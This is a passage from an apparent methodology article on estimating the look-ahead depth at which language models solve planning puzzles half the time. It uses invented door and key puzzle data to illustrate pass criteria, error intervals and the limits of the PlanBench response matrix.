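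The designer could use a key puzzle as a second domain. At three points on the route, the solver must choose one of several keys, only one of which opens a locked door a set number of doors ahead. The solver looks ahead to find out which lock is coming rather than to spot a dead end. The key puzzles may be harder overall, so the evaluator uses their depth-one items to estimate the domain constant, then predicts the difficulty of the deeper items.

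Suppose that the evaluator fits the formula to door puzzles of depths 1 to 4 and gets

b = −3 + 0.8 × depth

Plan length and description size do not affect the difficulty of these items. The depth-one key puzzles have an average difficulty of −1.5. The table shows two invented data sets that differ only on the held-out items.

| Held-out items | Predicted difficulty | Observed, data set 1 | Observed, data set 2 |
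|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, depth 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Doors, depth 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Keys, depth 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Keys, depth 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.1 |

The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing the held-out answers. Debnath and colleagues decided beforehand that ARC, a system they had trained to predict plan length, had to beat the best simpler method by more than ARC's own results varied between training runs. They reported that it failed. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.40 with plan length, compared with 0.66 for counting objects and 0.93 for an old planning heuristic that needs no training.

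For the door and key puzzles, a sensible rule is that every prediction must be within half a step of depth, or 0.4 units, and depth must predict better than both rivals. Data set 1 passes, with a largest error of 0.2 and a typical error (root mean square) of about 0.2. Both rivals have a typical error of 2.4 because they predict the same difficulty at every depth. If plan length had risen with depth in the test, the length-based rival could have predicted the door puzzles just as well.

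Data set 2 fails in two ways. Door puzzles of depth 6 are 2.1 units harder than predicted, equivalent to 2.6 extra steps. This suggests that the models reach a limit after depth 5. The key puzzles hardly get harder with depth, so the models have probably found a shortcut. For these puzzles, the rival predictions are typically off by 0.3 and the depth formula's by 2.2. The evaluator could still report depths up to 5 for the door puzzles, but none for the key puzzles.

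### Reporting a depth

If the check passes, the evaluator can convert a model's ability into the depth at which it succeeds half the time. For a model with an ability of 0.6, the door formula gives (0.6 + 3) / 0.8 = 4.5. The model solves about 60% of typical items at depth 4 and 40% at depth 5. In the key puzzles, where the constant is −2.3, the same ability corresponds to a depth of 3.6.

The interval must reflect uncertainty in both the model's ability and the fitted line. If their standard errors are 0.15 and 0.12 and the errors are independent, the combined standard error is 0.19 units, or 0.24 steps. The 95% interval for the door puzzles is then about 4.0 to 5.0. For the key puzzles, a standard error of 0.20 for the line would give an interval of 3.0 to 4.2. A safer method is to resample whole model families and items, refit everything each time and take the middle 95% of the resulting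 depths.

A complete report would read: "Without written reasoning, the model has a 50% success rate at depth 4.5 (95% interval 4.0 to 5.0) in door puzzles and at depth 3.6 (3.0 to 4.2) in key puzzles, for plans of 30 to 60 moves with three to six options per choice." A single depth for "planning" would hide the difference between the domains, and supporting it would take many more than two domains.

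Some models should not get a depth estimate even when the check passes. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, 22 of the 192 respondents gave the same result on every task, so AIMS has no finite ability estimate for them. Likewise, a model that solves every door puzzle should be reported only as "above depth 6", because the formula hasn't been tested beyond that depth. The evaluator should also withhold the estimate if a model often fails the depth-one controls, if many of its answers stop at the token limit, or if its success rate doesn't fall as depth increases.

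A 50% depth isn't comparable with the star-graph depths of Xu and colleagues. They required only that a model beat guessing, by a margin that a guessing model would reach about once in 100,000 tests.

### What PlanBench's response matrix can offer

An evaluator can try part of this analysis on public data. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* has item-level results for 270 benchmarks, including the PlanBench matrix of Valmeekam and colleagues, which covers 11,076 items and 42 respondents. The matrix comes with the complete prompts, the models' outputs and the original judgements of whether each plan was valid.

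The catalogue entry lists neither plan length nor planning depth. An evaluator could recover the number of objects from the prompts and compute plan lengths with a conventional planner. After removing runs in which models received feedback, they could fit difficulty to plan length and to description size in one domain, then test which better predicts difficulty in another. They could use the disguised domains to measure how much wording affects difficulty.

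But the matrix can't support a depth scale. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), most of the 600 Blocksworld problems in an early version of the benchmark have shortest plans of eight actions or fewer. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the number of objects and the plan length, but not look-ahead. Labeling each problem with a computed depth wouldn't help much, because Blocksworld requires no look-ahead when any valid plan counts as correct. Items that vary in look-ahead would have to come from a new generator.
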